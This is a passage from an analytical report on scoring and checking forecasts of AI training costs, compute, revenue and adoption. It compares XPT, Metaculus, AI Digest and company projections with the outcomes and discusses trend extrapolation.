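where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is no higher than x and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold x. For a forecast that consists of a single number, the CRPS is just the size of the error. Doubling the average quantile penalty, over many evenly spaced quantiles, gives nearly the same result, so researchers can estimate the CRPS from a survey that asks for enough quantiles.

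Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that the CRPS rewards forecasters for putting probability near the outcome, while the logarithmic score depends only on the probability density at the outcome. Ben, the invented forecaster from the discussion of survey questions, expected revenue of $2.7 billion but saw a 10% chance of an eightfold jump. Suppose a colleague agrees with him except that she thinks the jump is impossible. If the jump happens and ordinary scatter is small enough to ignore, Ben's CRPS on a base-10 logarithmic scale is 0.73 and his colleague's is 0.90. His score is only a fifth better, although he allowed for the jump and she did not. Under the logarithmic score, her penalty would be infinite.

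*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) raises a related objection, that the CRPS favours outcomes near a forecast's median even if the forecaster thought them unlikely. Someone who expects either a boom or a crash, with equal probability, will score at least as well in an uneventful year as in a boom or a crash. The paper recommends always including the logarithmic score. That is good advice for abrupt shifts, but the logarithmic score requires a probability density, which a survey that collects only three quantiles doesn't give. Researchers would have to fit a curve first, and the score would partly reflect the curve they chose.

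### Why growth forecasts belong on a logarithmic scale

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year for three years, ending up 125 times as large. One forecaster expected it to grow 2.5-fold a year, to about 16 times its original size, and another expected tenfold a year, to 1,000 times. Both were off by a factor of two in yearly growth. But if error is measured as the difference between the forecast and actual totals, the first forecaster's error is 109 and the second's is 875, about eight times as large. Ranking forecasters by this measure favours those who underestimate growth.

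On a base-10 logarithmic scale, both errors are 3 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.9. In general,

error in the logarithm = years ahead × error in the yearly growth rate,

with the growth rate also measured as a logarithm. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend this approach for epidemics, which also grow exponentially at first. When they rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a logarithmic scale, the ranking of the models changed. Missed upswings counted for more, and missed downturns after a peak counted for less.

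The lighter penalty for missed downturns is a drawback for a lender looking for forecasters who can foresee a fall in capex, because the lender's losses are in dollars. Such a lender would benefit from looking at both scores. But the largest series dominates averages on the ordinary scale. A 10% error in the four big technology companies' capex for 2026 is over $70 billion, about fifteen times Anthropic's revenue for 2025.

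### Calibration, accuracy and skill

Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability of an abrupt shift next year in each of twenty data series, and two then shift. Dan gives every series 10%. Eva and Finn single out the same five series, including the two that shift.

| Forecaster | Five singled-out series | Other fifteen | Brier score | Skill compared with a flat 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0% |
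| Eva | 40% | 0% | 0.06 | 33% |
| Finn | 80% | 0% | 0.10 | −11% |

Dan is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which series will shift. Eva is also calibrated, and she is more accurate than Dan. Finn knows as much as Eva but is so overconfident that he scores worse than Dan. Skill here means the improvement over a simple baseline, calculated as 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

Waghmare and Ziegel describe how to split an average score into parts:

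score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty measures the difficulty of the questions and is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for everyone. Discrimination is the credit for telling the series apart, which is 0.03 for both Eva and Finn. Finn's penalty for miscalibration is 0.04, because he said 80% for a quarter of the series when the true frequency was 40%. Anyone who knew that Finn's probabilities were usually twice the true frequency could halve them and get Eva's forecasts, but they would need a long record to learn this.

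Results also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. A rule that always predicts no shift gets a perfect score in every year without one, so even an excellent forecaster can't beat it until a shift comes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the absence of unlikely events as one reason individual participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) failed to beat simple rules.

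### Four misses out of ten

A forecaster gives 90% intervals for ten quantities, and four outcomes fall outside. If the misses are independent, a calibrated forecaster has a 34.9% chance of no misses, 38.7% of one, 19.4% of two and 5.7% of three, so

P(four or more misses) = 1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) ≈ 1.3%.

This would be fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, unless someone had picked the forecaster from a large group because of the misses. Among a hundred calibrated forecasters, about one will do this badly by chance.

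Ten AI forecasts are unlikely to be independent, however. If they cover the capex of four companies, the revenue of two developers and the sales of their suppliers, one boom can push most of the outcomes above their intervals at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a boom, in which each interval has a 55% chance of missing, and that each has a 5% chance of missing otherwise. The intervals are still correct, because

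0.10 × 55% + 0.90 × 5% = 10%.

But the probability of four or more misses is now about 9%, seven times as high as before. In the extreme case, a single boom decides all ten outcomes. A calibrated forecaster would then miss all ten intervals 10% of the time, and the ten outcomes would provide no more evidence than one.

A rough formula gives the number of independent questions to which n correlated ones are equivalent:

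n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between misses. In the example with the boom, ρ is 0.25, so the ten intervals are worth about three independent ones.

### Five years without a shift

For yearly break probabilities, the evidence comes in even more slowly. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability at 2% a year and another at 10%, and no shift occurs in five years. The first forecaster gave that a probability of 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 and the second 0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the quiet years favour 2% by

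0.90 / 0.59 ≈ 1.5 to 1.

If one forecaster puts the chance of a sudden shift at 2% a year and another at 10%, five years without a shift are about 1.53 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally plausible should then give the 2% forecast a 60% chance of being the right one. It would take about 35 years without a shift to favour it by 20 to 1. Scoring the forecasts adds no further evidence, because the difference between the forecasters' total logarithmic scores after five years, 0.43, is just the natural logarithm of 1.53.

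A shift is much more informative than a quiet year. It favours 10% over 2% by 5 to 1. If it came after five quiet years, the combined evidence would favour 10% by about 3.3 to 1, which is still weak evidence for choosing between probabilities that differ by a factor of five.

Forecasts of a shift's size are even harder to check. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that proper scoring rules can miss arbitrarily large differences in how forecasters treat extreme outcomes. For example, two forecasts of capex might be identical except that one includes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 90% fall. Their expected scores would be almost the same. Good coverage is also weak evidence that a forecast handles extremes well, since *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives examples of forecasts that are calibrated in the usual sense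 but unreliable for extreme outcomes.

### Problems with the record

Even after a question has resolved, the recorded answer may not match what happened. If an American developer secretly passes the threshold in RAND's question about 10^27 FLOP, the question will probably resolve "no", giving the consensus forecast of 86% a Brier score of 0.74 instead of 0.02. The forecasters would look badly wrong about compute when they were wrong only about disclosure. If a survey asked separately for the probability that a developer passes the threshold and the probability that this becomes publicly known, readers could at least see which one the forecaster had in mind.

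The published estimates used to resolve questions can also change afterwards. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% interval for the largest training run extends a factor of two either way, and the published estimate of that run has an independent error of the same size. If both errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the interval will contain the published estimate only about 75% of the time, and the forecaster will appear overconfident because of error in the published estimate. Organisers should name in advance the source and publication date that will decide the question. If the estimate later changes, they should rescore the forecasts to see whether the ranking changes too.

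Ambiguous questions and mistaken answers are especially harmful when the event is rare. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, report that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. They also built a system of AI agents to write and resolve 1,499 questions. A human expert checked 100 of its answers and found two yes-or-no answers reversed and two questions that the system should have annulled. If 1,000 questions each asked about an abrupt shift, 20 of the shifts really occurred, and 2% of the answers were reversed, the record would show about 39 shifts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave each shift a 2% chance would seem to have underestimated the risk by half.

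Annulled questions aren't a random sample. One question in the human check was annulled because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Similarly, if an AI company collapsed and stopped reporting its revenue, organisers might annul the question about whether its revenue would fall, removing the case that mattered most.

Selective publication distorts the record further. A bank that has made ten forecasts can advertise the three that came true, and after a crash journalists look for the people who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* how misleading it can be to judge forecasters only on extreme outcomes. They simulated one forecaster who used all the available information and another who used the same information but always added a large constant. Over all cases, their average errors were 0.64 and 2.51. Over only the highest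 5% of outcomes, the averages were 1.35 and 1.16, so the forecaster who always exaggerated looked better.

The same thing could happen with AI revenue. After the boom of 2026, the forecast of anyone who predicts a boom every year will look impressive. A fair comparison has to include the years without a boom too. Lerch and colleagues also examine scores that cover every case but give extra weight to extreme outcomes, and the well-informed forecaster again ranks first under these scores. It is also safe to select cases by what the forecaster said, for example by checking how often a crash followed when someone gave it at least a 30% chance.

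Finally, a panel's average forecast can shift because its membership changes. Suppose five panelists put the yearly chance of a break at 2% and five put it at 10%, for an average of 6%. If three of the second group leave, the average falls to 4.3%, although nobody has changed their mind. This could easily happen in LEAP, which lost almost a quarter of its respondents between its first two waves. Researchers can deal with this by comparing only the people who answered both times, but those who stay may still be more or less accurate than those who leave.

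### Substitutes for the missing outcomes

The most obvious remedy is to ask about many companies and countries. It takes on average about 36 independent series-years (one series observed for one year) to favour the correct yearly probability by 20 to 1 if 10% is right rather than 2%, and about 58 if 2% is right. Twelve independent series would provide that in three to five years. A system like the one Bosse and Mühlbacher's team built could write the questions with little effort, since it already drew on revenue forecasts for every S&P 500 company.

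Identifying the better forecasters takes more questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, puts the number at around 100 unique questions. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* compared a simulated perfect forecaster with one whose forecasts contained random error. For some sizes of error, the difference between the two was statistically significant less than half the time after 100 questions.

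Correlation between misses limits how much this remedy can achieve. If the correlation is 0.25, no number of questions can be worth more than 1 / 0.25 = 4 independent ones. Even questions about companies in different countries are not fully independent, because those companies buy chips from the same few suppliers. The questions would help most with shifts that begin at a single company, such as the loss of a major customer. Skill at predicting these shifts carries over to industry-wide ones only if both require the same kind of knowledge. That seems doubtful for a financial crash, because someone who knows one company's order book well may have no idea whether lenders are about to withdraw from the whole industry.

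Questions with shorter horizons resolve sooner. Forecasters could estimate capex every quarter and have twenty results in five years. But they can get next quarter's capex nearly right by reading the companies' guidance, which is little help in forecasting capex for 2029. Short-run skill carries over only if the same judgement is useful at both horizons. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warns that feedback on accuracy is slow in forecasting existential risk and that good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

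The most direct evidence comes from the XPT, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions in 2022 about threats to humanity, from the next few years to 2100. When 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

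Nobody yet knows which of the long-run estimates were right, so this doesn't show that short-run accuracy is useless for long-run forecasting. It does mean that readers can't use the short-run results to choose between the higher and lower estimates. The most and least accurate groups of participants were also only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, and luck on 38 questions would hide a modest correlation. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. The gap between the short and long horizons is much smaller for a forecast of AI capex in 2029 than in the XPT, so short-run accuracy may be more informative there.

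Researchers could also use calibration questions from similar fields, such as telecoms investment, solar panel production or the early growth of other software companies. Most experts know that telecoms investment crashed after 2000, so the researchers would have to hide the names and dates and show only the first part of each series. This would test whether people give sensible probabilities that a fast-growing series will break. The result would carry over to AI only if breaks in those fields are about as frequent and have similar warning signs. AI specialists also couldn't use what they know about chips or algorithms, so the test would probably favour superforecasters. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which work well in nuclear power and aerospace because engineers can list the possible failures, but engineers can't do this for the most advanced AI systems.

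The last option is to score forecasters against one another, for example by how well each predicts the panel's median. The results are available at once, even for questions about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that XPT participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of the risks. This is a reason to trust the lower estimates only if people who understand their peers also understand the risks. Participants' estimates were also highly correlated across quite different risks, so some of their disagreement may have reflected general optimism or pessimism.

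Scoring against a panel is also risky when most of its members have overlooked something. Suppose the median panelist gives a fall in AI capex a 2% chance, while one member has read the loan agreements and puts it at 40%. If she knows what the others think, she gets the best score by answering 2%. As with LEAP's scenario question, organisers should also ask for her own probability and keep it on record until the outcome is known.

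## How past estimates of compute, revenue and adoption turned out

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, about thirty superforecasters estimated the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Their median was $35 million, and a later estimate is about five times as high. Most other forecasts of AI spending and revenue that can now be checked were also too low, though usually by less.

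### The cost of the largest training run

The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, asked what a developer would spend on computation for a single experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, counting unreleased models. Participants discussed the question in teams and gave five percentiles for each date. For 2024, the superforecasters' typical 5th percentile was $10 million and their typical 95th was $70 million. The tournament's experts gave a higher median than the superforecasters, at $60 million, but at most six of the experts who answered specialised in AI. The others worked on different dangers, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, or on existential risk in general.

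The forecasts for 2050 implied very slow growth. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, calculates that the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 had spending double only every 8.4 years. That would take the largest experiment from $35 million to

35 × 2^(26 / 8.4) ≈ $300 million

by 2050. In a companion post, Hadshar puts the implied growth at 6–11% a year for superforecasters and 6–20% for experts, depending on the percentile. At 11% a year, the superforecasters' 95th percentile would rise from $70 million to about $1 billion. The typical superforecaster therefore gave a billion-dollar experiment in 2050 only about a 5% chance.

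Spending had been growing much faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, investment in large training runs grew by 26–151% a year between 2015 and 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* gives one estimate of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.1, based on data from 2009 to mid-2022. Epoch AI chose a range of 34–91% a year for its own projections. The tournament's participants could not have used this research because it was published after the tournament had closed.

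Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so the outcome is an estimate too. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) covers several years, and its first result, for either 2023 or 2024, was $178 million. That is 5.1 times the superforecasters' median, 3.0 times the experts' median and 2.5 times the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The $178 million figure is Metaculus' answer to a similar question, not an official XPT result. The XPT rules left the answer to a panel of experts if no authoritative source existed.

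The size of the forecasting error depends on which prices were used to estimate the actual cost. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose forecast Hadshar compares with the XPT's, says large companies pay two to three times less for computation than the usual rental price. If the $178 million reflects rental prices and the developer paid 2.5 times less, the true cost was about $71 million, at the edge of the superforecasters' range. The experts' median would then have been nearly right, but the superforecasters' median would still have been only half the true cost.

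Training costs kept growing without the slowdown that the forecasters expected. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Fortune (2024) that they were still roughly tripling each year, because compute was growing fourfold while efficiency gains reduced costs by a factor of only 1.3. Epoch AI's own range was probably too low as well. Its model started from $60 million for the largest run of 2023, which would have risen to $80–115 million after a year of 34–91% growth.

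### Why the XPT forecasts were so low

Some teams thought that training costs had already stopped growing. One wrote that costs seemed to have levelled off at around $10 million, since AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, Google's language model from 2022, had cost about the same. Another pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, although an earlier trend implied a cost of $0.2–1.5 billion by 2021. The stall in costs was an illusion, much like the apparent stall in training compute between 2017 and 2020.

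The forecasters had good reason to reject the fastest trend. In 2018 OpenAI had described a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. One team cited a calculation that, if this continued, the largest experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the budget of even the biggest companies. But that didn't justify forecasting growth of only 9%. By 2022 an analysis with more data had put the doubling time at about six months, or fourfold growth a year, which few of the forecasters who predicted slow growth seem to have considered.

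A forecaster could have accepted the $10 million starting point and still come much closer. With costs tripling each year, the 26 months to the end of 2024 give

10 × 3^(26/12) ≈ $108 million.

The median of $35 million implied growth of 78% a year from the same starting point. The superforecasters' medians implied that growth would fall to about 9% a year after 2024. They had in effect forecast a large slowdown, although the question wasn't about one.

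The other reasons for low forecasts varied in quality:

- **Money was getting tighter.** One team wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over" and mentioned cuts at Meta and Google. This was a fair description of 2022, but the cuts did not last. Four years later Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $515 billion in nine months.
- **Training data would run short.** Recent results from Google's DeepMind suggested that many models were too large for the amount of text used to train them. One team concluded that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, DeepMind's model of 2022. But training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, so a developer who follows this advice can train a smaller model on more text and spend just as much.
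- **Computation would get cheaper.** Several teams expected falling prices and better algorithms to hold down the cost of an experiment. Computation did get cheaper, and by Epoch AI's 2023 estimate it was already cheaper than the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024 allowed. The companies used the savings to train larger models.
- **Big experiments might not pay.** Some forecasters suspected that researchers had been "showing off" and that companies would soon come to their senses.

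A few participants argued for higher forecasts, citing competition between rich companies and the likelihood that spending would rise as AI created more value. Both arguments held up well. One team wanted to allow for a public project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but costs exceeded the forecasts without one.

Discussion moved the experts' estimates in the wrong direction. The experts started with much higher estimates than the superforecasters and lowered them during the tournament, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. The experts may have deferred to people with better forecasting records or been convinced by the evidence that costs had stalled. The two groups' estimates moved closer together but did not become more accurate overall.

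### Cotra's billion-dollar run

Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast in 2020 that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Her more conservative forecast was $300 million. Hadshar explains that the $1 billion figure was consistent with OpenAI's 2018 trend and with what a company like Google could afford. Cotra also thought that excitement about the technology would lead several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little at first.

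Cotra's forecast of $1 billion looks much better than the XPT's, although she made it two years earlier. Tripling the $178 million run's cost each year gives about $530 million for 2025 if the run dates from 2024, or $1.6 billion if it dates from 2023. Her forecast is within a factor of two of both.

However, Cotra expected costs to rise faster at first than they did. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a training run costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021, but in late 2022 the XPT teams knew of nothing much above $10 million. Part of the gap may be due to unreleased models, which Cotra expected to be two to eight times as expensive as published ones. Later growth made up much of the difference. In August 2022 she became less confident in the billion-dollar run because technology shares had slumped, which also led some XPT participants to lower their estimates.

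The forecasts differed more in method than in evidence. Many XPT forecasters multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Cotra estimated how much a company would eventually be willing to pay, and then how quickly spending would reach that level. Her estimate for 2040 was $100 billion for a single run, which assumed that companies worth about a trillion dollars could borrow against a large part of their value. Her method is better at allowing for a large rise, but it would also have given a high number if the companies had lost interest in AI, so one good result is not enough reason to prefer it in general.

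### Compute and cost questions on Metaculus

Metaculus's forecasters came closer on cost. Seventeen of them gave estimates for the year that resolved at $178 million. Metaculus reports a median of $128 million, with the middle half of the forecast between $60 million and $214 million. The outcome was inside that range and 1.4 times the median. But the question opened in June 2023, after GPT-4 came out, so these forecasters knew much more about current costs than the XPT participants did.

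Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) took forecasts from January 2021 to March 2025. A petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second. The question resolved at 31,700 petaFLOPS-days for one of its dates and 321,000 for another, which are 2.7 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

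Some of these results can't be used to grade the forecasters. One set of forecasts had a median of 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, with a middle half from 7,700 to 37,300. Metaculus has shown two different results beside it: 13,500, which would make the median slightly too high, and 321,000, which is nineteen times the median. The larger figure probably belongs to a different date, so automatic scoring could easily use the wrong result and rate a good forecast as a terrible one.

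The forecasts for a later date look good so far. For the earliest date without a result, the Metaculus median is 6.07 million petaFLOPS-days, or 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run known by July 2026, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP and came out four months after forecasting closed. The middle half of the forecast ran from 8 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 45. That equals more than two years of growth at fivefold a year, so an outcome inside the range would be weak evidence that the forecasters understood the trend.

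Some forecasts are never scored. A question opened by Metaculus (2024) about training at the scale of 10^26 FLOP stood at 90% when the site annulled it in January 2025. xAI trained a model with well over that much compute before the question was due to close, but forecasters got no credit in the official record for any insight they had about compute.

In an earlier Metaculus tournament, by contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in compute and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators, while underestimating progress on AI benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. The largest errors on compute came from jumps in the price of graphics processors, probably due to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Forecasters had expected computation to keep getting cheaper, but for a while it got more expensive. The analysis rests on few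 compute questions, and its author warns that nobody else has checked it thoroughly. Still, always raising compute forecasts, as the XPT results might suggest, would have made forecasts in this tournament less accurate.

### Revenue in 2025

The clearest test of revenue forecasts is a survey that AI Digest (2025), a site that explains AI progress, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It drew 421 respondents, mainly through the site's newsletter and social media. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue, or run rate, of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, based on 317 answers. In an analysis of the results, Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the median forecast.

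The respondents did not foresee how much customers would pay for AI, even though they expected it to become much more capable. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts of AI's abilities were quite accurate. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, they expected a top score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

Part of the error may come from an old starting point. The survey supplied run rates of $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $100 million for xAI, a total of $4.7 billion. The OpenAI figure dated from August 2024, however, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The error then splits into two factors:

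30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.40) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40.

The factor of 1.36 is the gap between the old and the updated baseline. The factor of 1.40 is actual growth in 2025 (4.75-fold) divided by the growth needed to get from $4.7 billion to $16 billion (3.4-fold).

This calculation assumes that respondents took $4.7 billion to be the figure for December. If they noticed that most of it dated from August, they were forecasting 3.4-fold growth over sixteen months, or about 2.5-fold a year. That agrees well with their written reasons, many of which mention growth of two to three times a year. An updated baseline would then have made no difference, because

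6.4 × 2.5 = 16.

On this reading, the respondents had correctly allowed for growth in late 2024, and their entire error came from underestimating growth in 2025. The survey doesn't show how many respondents reasoned each way, so the old baseline accounts for between none and about half of the error.

Some respondents may also have forecast the wrong quantity. If the combined run rate rose steadily from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the companies' revenue over the whole of 2025 was about

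(30.4 − 6.4) / ln(30.4 / 6.4) ≈ $15 billion.

Someone who thought the survey question meant revenue for the full year would therefore have been almost exactly right with an answer of $16 billion. Epoch AI doubts that this misreading accounts for the low forecasts. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year. The other 22 explanations were too vague to classify, so misreading could account for some of the low answers but probably not the median.

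Extending the growth in the survey's own background figures would have given a higher forecast. OpenAI's run rate had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion eight months later, and at the same growth rate it would have reached $18 billion by December 2025. Anthropic's had grown about tenfold in a little over a year, and at that rate it would have reached around $6 billion. The two add up to about $24 billion, so on a logarithmic scale nearly two-thirds of the error came from forecasting slower growth than in the recent past, and the rest came from growth speeding up.

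The right starting dates are easy to choose in hindsight, though. OpenAI's run rate rose only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, a growth rate of 1.4-fold a year. A forecaster who looked at the latest two figures had some reason to think the boom was fading. The bend in Anthropic's revenue a year later could mislead forecasters in the same way.

The respondents' ranges were too narrow for revenue as well. Of the 111 valid 80% intervals, 57.7% contained the outcome. Everyone was forecasting the same number, so these were not 111 separate tests. Across the seven quantities for which the survey collected intervals, the share of intervals that contained the outcome averaged 77%, close to the intended 80%. Revenue had the lowest share, followed by a cybersecurity benchmark at 70%.

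After 2025, people should have expected revenue to grow more than two- to threefold. Growth at that rate from $30.4 billion would give $61–91 billion at the end of 2026. The latest reported run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic already total roughly $115 billion, excluding xAI.

### What the companies expected

OpenAI's own projection was much better than the survey's median. In September 2024, OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. AI Digest included this projection in its notes to respondents and added that the run rate at the end of 2025 would have to be higher. Fast growth would make it much higher. If revenue had grown steadily from a run rate of $3.6 billion in August 2024 and totaled $11.6 billion in 2025, the run rate at the end of 2025 would have been about $20 billion.

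That is $4 billion more than the median respondent expected from all three companies together. It is also close to OpenAI's actual result, since Anthropic finished 2025 at $9 billion, which leaves at most $21 billion of the combined $30.4 billion for OpenAI. The respondents either gave the projection little weight or never worked out what it implied. Skepticism about a company's own projection was reasonable, but believing this one would have made their forecasts more accurate.

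The available run rates suggest that OpenAI's revenue for the year was also near its projection. Its run rate was about $5.5 billion at the start of 2025, and steady growth to $21 billion by the end would give revenue of about $12 billion. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the same calculation gives $3.5 billion for Anthropic, whose share-sale filing showed $4.59 billion. That estimate was presumably too low because much of Anthropic's growth came early in the year.

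Anthropic reportedly projected a revenue run rate of $1 billion by the end of 2024, slightly more than the roughly $0.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates it reached. Two projections are far too few to show that companies forecast well. Both also covered little more than a year, and managers can already see many of the contracts and subscriptions that will bring in revenue over that period.

Physical expansion has surprised outside analysts too. In mid-2025, S&P Global forecast that American data centres would reach 58 gigawatts by the end of the year, which was only about 10% too low. But the total had been about 51 gigawatts at the start of the year, so even with half the year gone, the analysts expected full-year growth of 13%, about half the actual 25%.

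Estimates of what companies could afford became outdated even faster. The XPT team that rejected the possibility of a $200 billion experiment by 2024 thought that sum was larger than any company's entire budget. The team was right that nobody would spend that much on an experiment by then, but Microsoft alone now plans to invest $170 billion in 2026, on buildings and chips for many purposes rather than one training run. A limit based on 2022 budgets would have been a poor guide to 2026 spending because companies' income grew and they devoted much more of it to AI.

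### Adoption and public concern

Forecasts of adoption are harder to check because the surveys keep changing. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months, and their answers can be compared with what firms report later. But since November 2025 the Bureau's question has also covered uses outside production. A firm that used AI only for marketing could have said in August 2025 that it would not be using AI in six months, then reported in February 2026 that it was. Its forecast would look wrong even though it had correctly predicted its own behaviour, which had not changed.

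Expectations from late May to November 2025 therefore have no matching outcome, and comparing them with answers to the new question would make firms seem far too cautious. A fair test can use only expectations whose six months end before the question changed, or those that firms gave in answer to the new question. The switch to the term "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 may invalidate another half-year of comparisons.

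Even a fair comparison of the totals is weak evidence of whether individual firms know what they will do. Suppose that 10 of 100 firms use AI and another six expect to start. If only three of the six do so, and two firms that had no such plans also start, 15 firms will be using it. That is close to the expected 16, although five firms were wrong about themselves. Such errors cancel out in ordinary times. In a recession, most of the errors would be in the same direction, and firms' expectations would be least reliable just when forecasters needed them to predict an abrupt shift.

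Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected AI to attract much more public concern than it did. The survey asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, up from about 0.4%, and the outcome was 0.625%. Some respondents with especially high forecasts had expected job losses or safety worries to cause a jump in public attention. The outcome is imprecise because shares this small depend on a handful of people in each poll, but it is well below 2%.

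The same people underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Customers can start paying for a useful tool within days, but people name a new technology as the country's biggest problem only if they consider it more serious than inflation, immigration or the government itself. Even if AI's abilities change suddenly, social measures may not all change at the same speed.

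### Misjudged trends and missed shifts

The table gives the outcome divided by the forecast. A ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Median or projection | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters: costliest run by end of 2024 | $35 million | At least $178 million | 5.1 |
| XPT experts: the same | $60 million | At least $178 million | 3.0 |
| Metaculus: costliest run, first year to resolve | $128 million | $178 million | 1.4 |
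| AI Digest: combined run rate, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| OpenAI: its own revenue in 2025 | $11.6 billion | Roughly $12 billion or more | 1.0 or more |
| S&P Global: US data centre power, end of 2025 | 58 GW | 64 GW | 1.1 |
| AI Digest: share naming technology as top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 0.3 |

The XPT participants expected growth in training costs to slow and then almost stop, but costs continued to roughly triple each year. S&P's analysts made a smaller error of the same kind. They expected growth in power use to fall by about half, but it continued at its old rate. Both groups forecast, at least implicitly, a sudden change that did not occur.

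Revenue forecasts were too low mostly because they assumed slower growth than the recent rate, but growth also sped up. Extending the recent trend would still have given an estimate about $6 billion too low. Whether the increase in growth counts as an abrupt shift depends on the threshold.

The high forecasts also had different causes. The jump in graphics processor prices was a real but temporary interruption that forecasters didn't foresee. Some respondents forecast a surge in public concern that never happened. A forecast of no change would have come much closer, at about 0.4%.

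Costs, revenue and data centres are all part of the same boom, so the forecasts that were too low may reflect only one or two independent surprises. They also cover years in which spending never collapsed, so forecasters who sensibly allowed for a crash look too cautious.

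## How well trend extrapolation does against experts

Assuming that the cost of a training run triples each year would have given a more accurate forecast for 2024 than the XPT's superforecasters did, and extrapolating the growth in AI Digest's own background figures would have been more accurate than its median respondent. But it is easy to find a trend that fits once the outcome is known. A fairer test would be to choose the rule in advance, apply it to many data series and record its typical error.

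### Building an extrapolation

The forecaster first chooses a window, the stretch of past data used to estimate growth. The simplest method then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the data and extends it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary, so a year 30% above trend has no effect on later years.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead:

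y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ its average yearly change and n a random shock. Here a shock lasts, because the next year's growth starts from wherever the last year ended. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds μ for each year ahead. The estimate of μ is just the last value in the window minus the first, divided by the number of years, so one freak value at the end distorts both the growth rate and the starting level.

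Let K be the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of yearly changes in the window and τ the number of years ahead. The average of (error / K)² is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first τ comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The τ²/m comes from the error in μ, which the forecast repeats every year. The fraction in front allows for the fact that K is itself an estimate. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of K:

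| Years ahead | Window of 5 yearly changes | Window of 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

If a company's yearly growth typically differs from its average by a factor of 1.5, K is about 0.41. With the shorter window, the typical error three years ahead is then a factor of 3.5. Epoch AI's interval of fourfold to sixfold for growth in training compute accounts for the error in μ but not for future shocks.

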